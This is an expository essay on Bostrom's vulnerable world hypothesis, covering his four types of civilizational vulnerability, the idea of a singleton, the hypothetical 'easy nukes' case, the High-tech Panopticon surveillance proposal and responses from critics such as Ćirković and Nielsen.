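# Types of civilizational vulnerability and the global powers each would require

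## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the idea of a singleton

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point very probably devastate civilization, unless the world first acquires much stronger policing, much stronger global governance, or both. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this claim, sorted the possible dangers into four types and asked what could avert each. His answer leads to his older idea of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

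Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray balls are moderately harmful or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent what they have invented. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as technology, as well as machines.

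Inventions have destroyed societies before, and European ships and weapons did roughly this to many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. But they were not black balls, because a black ball ruins the civilization that invents it, and these inventions came from elsewhere.

In its precise form, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means by this a world order with three features:

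- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states or protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
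- Diverse motivations. There are many actors, both people and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them act largely for money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "semi-anarchic" to describe both the absence of any authority above states, which scholars of international relations call "anarchy", and a lack of control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. A society can survive that failure rate as long as a murderer can kill only a few people, but it might not if each murderer could destroy a city. Bostrom treats both kinds of anarchy as matters of degree.

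"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. By comparison with the economic threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less during the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

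Bostrom sets the bar for harm below human extinction, though he notes that a version of the hypothesis could use extinction instead. He chose the lower bar because he wanted to know when harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving the default condition. He supposes that someone who distrusts government surveillance would still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower bar makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also includes some disasters from which humanity could recover, and drastic remedies are harder to justify against those.

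Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability may close again, for instance when someone invents an affordable defence, or people may "stabilize" the world against it by changing the default condition enough to prevent catastrophe. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves the overall balance, including the harm such institutions could do, to further analysis.

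### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes the following types.

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to act in ways that do so or risk doing so.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
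- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated actors would decide to use it and would cause devastation by accident.

These types differ in the cause of the failure, not in the kind of technology involved. Nuclear weapons could fall under three of them, depending on facts of physics and engineering. If anyone could build a bomb from household materials, the world would have a Type-1 vulnerability. If only large states could build one, but the first to strike would escape retaliation, the vulnerability would be Type-2a. If the first test had ignited the atmosphere through an error that nobody could reasonably have caught, the vulnerability would have been Type-0. One type can also cover technologies with little in common. Bostrom suggests that a Type-2a danger might come from biological weapons, swarms of killer drones, very precise manufacturing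 or artificial intelligence.

A Type-1 vulnerability arises when too many people are able to cause mass destruction. Very few people want to destroy a city, and they are not a great worry while only a handful of actors have the means, but they become one if everyone does. Both Type-2 vulnerabilities arise from incentives that would lead ordinary actors to cause harm, such as fear of a rival's attack or the wish to save money. In Type-2a, the bad incentives affect a few actors who are each powerful enough to cause the disaster. In Type-2b, they affect so many actors that no single actor's choice makes much difference.

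Type-0 vulnerabilities are a matter of bad luck, and Bostrom defines them narrowly enough to exclude many accidents. If a government runs a risky experiment because it fears that a rival will run it first, he classes the resulting disaster as Type-2a, because the rivalry caused it, even though no one intended it. In a Type-0 case, the people in charge would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The type is numbered 0 because it can also be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, with no ill-intentioned actors needed for devastation.

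### Four routes to stabilization

The hypothesis contains several conditions, and each of them suggests a way out. Bostrom lists four:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that the world no longer holds a large population of actors with the usual human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, which is the capacity within each state to stop individuals or small groups, including those whom no punishment deters, before they carry out a highly illegal act. In its most complete form it would involve universal surveillance.
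4. Establish effective global governance, which is the capacity to solve the gravest coordination problems between states even when they have strong reasons to defect from an agreement or to refuse to sign one.

He concludes that restricting technology and changing motives can help at the margin but cannot serve as general solutions.

Bostrom argues against a general halt to technology. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

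Bostrom does support some limited restrictions. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes weapons material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. The wider principle is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defence arrives before the threat or soon after it. This can be worth doing even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because the order of arrival still matters. It requires some foresight about which technologies are dangerous, whereas in the original urn metaphor the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour, and ties some of them together with strings so that pulling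 out one drags others along.

Differential development mostly gains time. It offers no lasting solution when defences are much harder to build than weapons, or when attackers keep the advantage even after technology has advanced about as far as it can. Targeted restrictions also depend on the remaining routes more than they first appear to. Some countries already vet the staff of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom points out that this vetting is not coordinated globally, so a malicious person can look for a country with laxer rules.

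Whether changing people's motives would work depends on the type of vulnerability. For Type-1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate rests on how little anyone knows in advance about how destructive a new technology will be. If an invention allows an average person to kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks the true figure is roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. That range covers almost four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers saves civilization only if the invention's destructiveness falls in the band where the full number would have been enough to destroy it and half would not. That band is a factor of two wide, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is some 8 per cent of the range. If a single attacker is enough, the residual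 would have to shrink to zero.

Changing people's motives is more promising when few people have the means to cause a catastrophe. When a dangerous technique is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, screening those specialists could lower the risk for some years. In Type-2a cases, the actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states, and a more peaceable attitude in even a few governments could help a great deal. Bostrom remarks that an incentive to strike first would be far less alarming between countries with a relationship like that of Finland and Sweden.

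Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a simple model. Some private action saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income, and civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that half of humanity would give in at an X of perhaps less than 1 per cent, partly because most people give so little to global charity. He concedes that the figure could be higher, since people may be more reluctant to contribute to a harm than they are willing to pay for a good. If a dramatic rise in altruism doubled this threshold from 1 to 2 per cent of income, it would avert disaster only where the private gain lay between those two figures. Civilization would still collapse if the gain were larger.

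In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that modest versions of both routes deserve more attention. On technology, he compares the pessimist to a driver who knows nothing about engines and concludes that nobody could find the fault in a broken car. A mechanic can find it by using a mental map of the parts and how they connect. Similarly, he argues, researchers could map possible technologies, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the black balls before anyone draws them from the urn. Aerospace and other industries already use forecasting methods that begin to do this.

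Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed set of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant share of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If so, resisting totalitarianism and deradicalizing its followers and victims would shrink the residual, while expanded surveillance and policing might enlarge it.

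The mapping proposal is useful but not sufficient, because somebody would still have to keep every laboratory in every country away from the dangers on the map. Ćirković sets that step aside for the purposes of his argument. A good map could also guide someone who wants to cause harm; Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself raise risk by producing dangerous information. The claim about totalitarianism is plausible, though its main illustration is a novel and Ćirković himself calls for more research. If it is right, it matters most as a warning about preventive policing, because a surveillance system could help create the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to the original framework rather than a refutation of it, which seems right.

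Bostrom finds similar limits in four narrower measures:

- Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the secret.
- Control of materials fails when the materials are already everywhere.
- The threat of punishment does not move the apocalyptic residual.
- Greater caution by one actor achieves little if less cautious actors follow close behind.

That leaves policing, which works inside states, and governance, which works between them. He argues that some vulnerabilities require only policing, some only governance, and some both. Both are needed when individuals must be prevented from doing something and some governments would rather not stop them.

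### What a singleton is

Governance strong enough to bind every state could take many institutional forms. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already proposed the term "singleton" for all of them. In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

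A world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, is one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine would be another, if nothing else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency in his broad sense. A moral code that enforced itself might also count. For example, a code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it were detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, it would be a singleton.

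The essential property these arrangements share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. This kind of problem arises when all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by not holding back. In an arms race, the standard example, two rivals would both be safer and richer without the weapons, but neither dares to stop alone. A single agency at the top has no rival at that level to race against. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he says it could be a bad one, in which case a whole civilization would go bad.

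A minimal singleton is a singleton that has only the powers needed for a short list of protective functions. An agency that can defeat every challenger can still be minimal, because "minimal" refers to the scope of its powers. A singleton has the highest rank, which means that no other agency can overrule it, however few matters it decides. A world body could have the final word on whether anyone may build a certain weapon and have no say over schools, marriage, wages or most of the law.

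Bostrom writes that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as basic security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. The governance he thinks his later argument about vulnerability supports would also have a short list of tasks: preventing wars between great powers, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulating potential black-ball technologies and managing the very worst tragedies of the commons. It need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else.

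The idea of a minimal singleton still faces two difficulties. A body with no influence on matters as large as taxation and territory would barely fit the 2005 definition, so a minimal singleton must at least control whichever major features of the world its protective work touches. The "subtle enforcer" is also a weaker precedent than it looks. A superintelligent machine that interfered very little would presumably still be able to interfere a great deal, so the example illustrates restraint in using power more than limited power. The idea is coherent, but that does not settle how much power a short list of protective functions would require.

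### Function, mandate and power

The phrase "global powers" conflates functions, mandates and powers. A function is what someone has to achieve, a mandate is what a body has authority to do, and a power is its means of doing it.

One function of a caretaker in a block of flats is to keep a burst pipe from flooding the building. The caretaker's mandate, written into every lease, allows entry to a flat without permission only in an emergency. The caretaker's power is a master key, which opens every door at any time, even when the lease forbids entry.

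The same key can also be used to reach a fire or a gas leak, so one key can serve all three functions. But some functions do not need it. A shut-off valve in the basement would stop the flood without anyone entering a flat. The valve is also a power, but a much narrower one, since it cannot be used to read the tenants' letters.

Bostrom considers a comparable gap between power and mandate when he discusses building surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused until a danger appears. The mandate would be narrow at first, but the capacity for a wider one would already exist.

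The four types of vulnerability raise two questions. The first is whether stopping a lone attacker, restraining a nuclear-armed state, changing the habits of millions of people and catching an unforeseen accident are separate tasks or versions of the same one. The second is whether each task needs its own power, or whether a world authority able to perform one could already perform more or less all of them.

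## Easy nuclear weapons: stopping individuals before they act

Bostrom's main example of a Type-1 vulnerability starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is known to have ever had one.

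In Bostrom's "easy nukes" counterfactual, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by using a battery to send an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Nothing like this works in reality, but Bostrom uses the scenario to ask what a government could do if it did.

How vulnerable civilization would be depends on how easy the weapons are to make. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would certainly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. The main change would be a greater threat from well-resourced groups such as al-Qaeda or the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, both of which tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom's story concerns the easy end of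 this range, where one person can destroy a city without help.

### Why secrecy, control of materials and deterrence fail

In the story, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret and that other physicists will eventually have the same idea. Few will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. He recruits Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government closes university physics departments and cannot tell the public why. Dismissed students and professors speculate about the reason, and some work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle. Spies and disgruntled employees carry it abroad, where scientists are also discovering it themselves.

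A secret known to enough people will probably leak, even if each of them is unlikely to reveal it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of releasing the secret, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it, the probability of a leak is 63 per cent with a hundred people and above 99 per cent with five hundred. Bostrom calls a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning people judge the same question differently and the one with the most mistaken judgement may decide for everybody.

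Attempts to keep nuclear research secret have had mixed results. Szilard persuaded some colleagues to hold back work on fission before the Second World War. In the late 1970s, however, the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Its writer argued that secrecy sustained the nuclear establishment. Bostrom thinks scientists' attempts to censor themselves have mostly been half-hearted and ineffective, though he notes that a successful attempt might never appear in the public record.

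Controlling materials works better in reality, where fissile material is scarce and hard to make, so governments can watch a small number of facilities. In the counterfactual, the materials are glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere. A government could ban glass manufacture and confiscate window panes and batteries, but it could hardly abolish metal, broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape, and some people would hide what they had. Bostrom expects the political will for such measures to appear only after several cities had been destroyed.

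In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. The authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, raid homes, reward informants and monitor all digital activity. In the pessimistic version, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. Even then, the knowledge could survive, or a later civilization could rediscover it. Controlling materials that are household goods therefore still requires intense surveillance, and it also deprives people of most of modern life.

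Deterrence works only on people who care what happens to them afterwards. Bostrom lists several motives for destroying a city: ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, and curiosity about what would happen. The near certainty of arrest might stop an extortionist, who presumably wants to live to spend the money, but it would not stop someone who expects to die in the explosion. Punishment also comes too late to save the city, even if the police catch every perpetrator the next day.

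### How many attackers the police would have to stop

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, whom no punishment deters. He does not calculate how reliable the police would then have to be, but a rough estimate is possible. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 would-be attackers. If each tries to destroy one city, and the world will accept losing no more than 100, the police must stop at least 7,900 of them, or 98.75 per cent. In general, the required rate is 1 − *L*/(*f* × *N*), where *L* is the number of losses the world will accept, *f* is the fraction of people in the residual and *N* is the world's population.

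| Size of the residual | Would-be attackers | Share to stop, to lose at most 100 cities | Share to stop, to lose at most 10 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 87.5% | 98.75% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 98.75% | 99.875% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 99.875% | 99.9875% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 99.9875% | 99.99875% |

If the residual, meaning the people who would destroy a city if they could, grows tenfold, the share of them that the police can miss falls to a tenth of what it was. Losses would stay within 100 cities without any policing only if the residual shrank to 100 people, or one in 80 million of the world's population.

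A limit of 100 lost cities is arbitrary, but it would probably keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. If nobody stopped any of the 8,000 attackers, they would reach that total by killing an average of 150,000 people each, while 100 attackers would have to kill an average of 12 million each. The economic collapse that followed the loss of 100 cities might still cross his economic threshold.

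The calculation also covers only one wave of attackers, but some people in each new generation come to want the same thing. If the whole residual renewed itself every 70 years, the world would lose another 100 cities each time, even if the police always stopped 98.75 per cent of attackers.

Bostrom mentions an even harder challenge, in which a single success might be enough to destroy everything. The police would then have to stop all 8,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, that chance could be no higher than about one in 800,000 for the world to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all.

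The argument here depends on the size of the residual, which one critic thinks Bostrom overemphasizes. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes ubiquitous real-time surveillance as things stand, arguing among other things that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely right, but the easy-nukes scenario needs only people who would each destroy one city, because their separate attacks could add up to a catastrophe that none of them intended.

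There is little evidence on how many people would use an easily made nuclear weapon. Bostrom points to malicious hackers, who already paralyse city services for ransom, politics or curiosity, but he concedes that far fewer of them would use a nuclear weapon. He also suggests that the number could rise after the first attack, because everybody would then know it was possible. Nobody has measured the share of people who would do it, and it could be well below one in a million. But even at one in ten million, police would still have to stop seven out of eight attackers worldwide before they acted.

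### The High-tech Panopticon

As an example of the very intensive surveillance that might let police achieve such rates, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The system works in four steps.

1. *Monitoring.* Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. The tag encrypts its video and sound and uploads them continuously. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
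2. *Automated classification.* Software interprets the recordings in real time. It classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. *Human review.* If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several large monitoring stations that operate around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches the video and listens to the sound.
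4. *Dispatch.* The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or request a better view. If that is not enough, the officer can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few who persist after repeated warnings.

The system automatically blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

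He also considers a hypothetical price of about US$140 to monitor one person for a year. At that price, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would then probably save money even without any threat to civilization, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He argues that the falling cost of cameras, storage and automated analysis may soon make such a price possible.

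Accuracy may be harder to achieve than funding and staffing. Suppose the software raised one false alarm per person per year. Officers would have to check eight billion alarms a year, or about 22 million a day. At five minutes each, this would occupy some 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a world police force could recruit. But if each of the 8,000 real plotters also raised one alarm, only one alarm in a million would be genuine. An officer who cleared 96 alarms a day, 250 days a year, would see a genuine one about once in forty years. To reach the 98.75 per cent rate, the software and the officers together could miss no more than one plotter in eighty.

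Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could review clips instead of professional officers. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least ten found it suspicious. At the same rate of false alarms, every person on Earth would have to judge about 100 clips a year.

Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from innocent behaviour. Preparations for an easy nuclear attack would be hard to distinguish, since people handle glass, metal and batteries all day, and they may also be quick. Repeated warnings give a misunderstood hobbyist a fair chance to explain, but they also give a plotter who already has the parts time to finish. The quicker the recipe, the earlier an officer has to intervene, and an early intervention has to rely on signs of interest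 or intention, such as what a person has been reading. The Panopticon could supply such signs because it would show the authorities everything people type and everything on their screens. Used this way, it would be closer to policing thought than a description of hand movements and nearby objects suggests.

Bostrom mentions milder versions. The authorities might require the tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern", or keep the necessary equipment from people they only weakly suspect. Neither works well in this scenario, because a list covers only people who are already suspected, and nobody can deny a suspect a material as common as glass.

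A harsher alternative would be to imprison anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. Bostrom expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters and the indicators identified all of them, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

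Most police work begins after a crime or a report, and arresting one offender helps to discourage others. Under the Panopticon, police have to act while an attack is still being prepared. They have to watch people who have given no cause for suspicion, since the next attacker may have no record. They also have to stop people physically, because the residual includes those whom no penalty would deter. Coverage has to extend across borders too, since an attacker could prepare in any state that refused to police its citizens in this way.

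Ordinary police forces can fail at all of this and still keep a society safe, because the offenders they miss do limited damage. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range. That seems credible for weapons that take a team months to build, but it is much less credible for a bomb that one person can assemble from household items.

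Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to stop activities that a very large supermajority of both the population and the domestic groups that hold power strongly rejects. Destroying a city meets this standard, but so might some things that do little harm, since large majorities have also strongly rejected minority religions and sexual practices. Bostrom warns that universal surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its will on every part of life, and that people who know they are always being recorded may become guarded and conventional. A safer rule would permit policing only of named acts, such as preparing to kill thousands of people.

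Either rule would limit only what officers could look for. The cameras would still record every conversation, so the power would be equally wide whether the rule was narrow or broad.

### Building the system before the danger appears

Although the system is very intrusive, Bostrom argues against waiting to build it until somebody discovers an easy way to destroy cities. A reliable surveillance network would take many years to build, and winning political support would take longer, but there could be only hours or days of warning. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week and that a popular blogger, looking for page views, is now explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

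This is why he considers building the capacity in advance. The cameras and monitoring stations would exist, but the authorities would use them far less than they could until a danger appeared. The world would have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, while daily life remained largely free of intense control.

The main objection to such surveillance is the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which the tools for a police state are already in place and somebody only has to use them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials activated only by warrant and used lawfully for many years. Sanchez argued that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it fell to people who would misuse it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

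Bostrom accepts that preparing the system carries this risk, but argues that a careful project in calm times might lower the total risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse project that frightened governments would otherwise launch during a crisis. He adds that even a net increase might be worth accepting to gain protection against Type-1 threats.

The first reply depends on a crisis being likely. If no easy weapon ever appears, the calm project prevents no panicked one and only adds a danger. Bostrom also describes a gradual route that needs no crisis, in which each new form of monitoring is convenient or profitable, until only "one more turn of the screw" separates the result from the Panopticon. A society on that path may face the problem that a standby system poses even if it never decides to build one, which strengthens the case for safeguards.

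The reliability of a system on standby is also hard to establish. Bostrom notes that a surveillance system might have bugs or flaws in its institutional design that show up only after a period of normal operation. A standby system has had no such period at full strength. Operators could run exercises with people pretending to be attackers, but real attackers would adapt to the system in ways the exercises missed. The first real test of whether police could stop 98.75 per cent of attackers would therefore come when attackers already had the bomb.

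Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to limit abuse of the surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each decision-maker would receive only the information that the task legitimately required, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks that, with clever design, machine learning and cryptography, there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and partly resists misuse.

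Later work has made the idea more precise. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) credits the term "structured transparency" to the engineer Eric Drexler and sets out a framework for using new technical tools to control information flows more exactly. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) defines structured transparency as settling who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. This approach draws on work by Nissenbaum, who argues that people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows in ways that suit the setting. A patient, for example, wants a doctor but not an employer to see their medical record.

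The Panopticon needs to pass on very little information. An officer needs to know immediately that a particular person is assembling a weapon, and only in order to stop that person. If software could send only that message and keep everything else sealed, the system would reveal little about anyone else. False alarms make this hard, because an officer has to look at each suspicious scene to decide whether it is innocent. At the earlier assumed rate of one false alarm per person per year, a stranger would look into everyone's life annually.

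*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* is more cautious than Bostrom. It concludes that the methods can ease the trade-off between privacy and performance but "are not complete solutions in and of themselves", and it presents itself as an attempt to begin conversations on the subject. The paper makes useful progress on limiting what officials see, but it is far from showing that a system covering eight billion people could catch nearly every attacker and still resist abuse by a government that controlled the police, the courts and the companies running the servers.

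Requiring several parties to consent guards best against a single corrupt official or captured agency. It works less well when a government can pressure all the parties at once, or when they panic together. Refusing is hardest during the emergency that would justify switching the system on, when the parties might have only hours to decide. Bostrom also warns that even a system that worked perfectly and stayed uncorrupted might inspire other governments to build their own without the democratic controls, a problem no internal safeguard can solve.

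### Objections to the remedy

Scholars of international relations have objected to the whole direction of the argument. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far that an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing of small acts everywhere. Ćirković replies that critics have partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures are meant to be proportionate to the threat, but concedes that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon.

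A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's writer agreed that Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance, not an overall verdict, but still rejected his narrower claim about what mass surveillance would achieve and saw the Panopticon as mostly a rhetorical device.

Bostrom's conditional wording answers the charge that he recommends building the system now, but it does not fully answer Hobson and Corry. His timing argument would give a government a reason to build before any danger was visible, when there would be little to guide a judgment about what was proportionate. The public would have to trust officials who said that the threat justified the system and that explaining why would be dangerous.

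Ćirković worries that surveillance could enlarge the residual. In the vicious circle he describes, governments strengthen surveillance and policing in small steps until they reach a creeping totalitarianism, and the people it radicalizes then seem to justify still more surveillance.

If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 people, the police would have to stop 99.375 per cent of attackers to hold losses to 100 cities. If they stopped only 98.75 per cent, the world would lose 200. At that rate, the system would be worse than having no police only if it multiplied the residual more than eightyfold, to over 640,000 people. Once the easy bomb exists, the vicious circle is therefore a drawback of surveillance but probably not a decisive objection to it.

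During the standby period, by contrast, the system would stop no nuclear attackers because nobody would have the bomb yet, but it could already be embittering people who would be ready to use one later. If the easy bomb never came, any bitterness the system had caused would have been for nothing.

The size of the effect is unknown, and Ćirković offers no data on how many people turn against humanity under totalitarian rule. He notes that even the novel he chose shows more than one cause, since Ye Wenjie's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would do little to reduce Type-1 risk, so even doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Ćirković's more defensible claim is that governments should at least avoid policies that increase the number of potential attackers.

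Ćirković also lists Liedo and Rueda among the critics who have discussed Bostrom's suggestions, but their article has little bearing on surveillance. In *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, Liedo and Rueda (2021) ask whether transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology, is compatible with valuing human fragility. They mention the vulnerable world hypothesis once, in a footnote, as an example of planetary vulnerability, which they leave aside. Their main argument is that nobody can abolish vulnerability and that some of it sustains care between people. Deciding whether the police should watch everyone to protect cities would take a separate argument, which they do not offer.

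Nielsen (2023) responds more directly in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asking whether the world contains "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easily executed recipes that are nearly impossible to govern and could end humanity or at least cause catastrophic damage. Someone who thinks such recipes will probably never appear holds something close to what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, that it is extremely unlikely any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen treats the Vulnerable and Friendly World Hypotheses as the ends of a continuum. He implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now doubts it.

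His reasons mostly concern how unreliable people's intuitions are. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The energy in a nuclear weapon is also cheap, since a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much as $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. Most actors can't get nuclear weapons because the special materials are hard to obtain, and that difficulty depends on facts about nature that nobody knew in 1933.

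Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea implausible. But someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sands, and the burning magnesium would free more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, spreading the fire across the planet. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how a civilization could be safe only because it doesn't know how to destroy itself.

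The planet's survival for billions of years is weak evidence that no simple recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen argues that chance explores only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can search in the right place. This gives no reason to think that an easy recipe exists, and Nielsen does not claim that one does. He also points out that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a recipe is ruinous. A pathogen's effect, for example, depends on which immunities people already have, so defences can stop a recipe from being ruinous.

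He is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy, recalling the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag. He suspects other solutions exist, though he does not say which is the most promising. He asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere.

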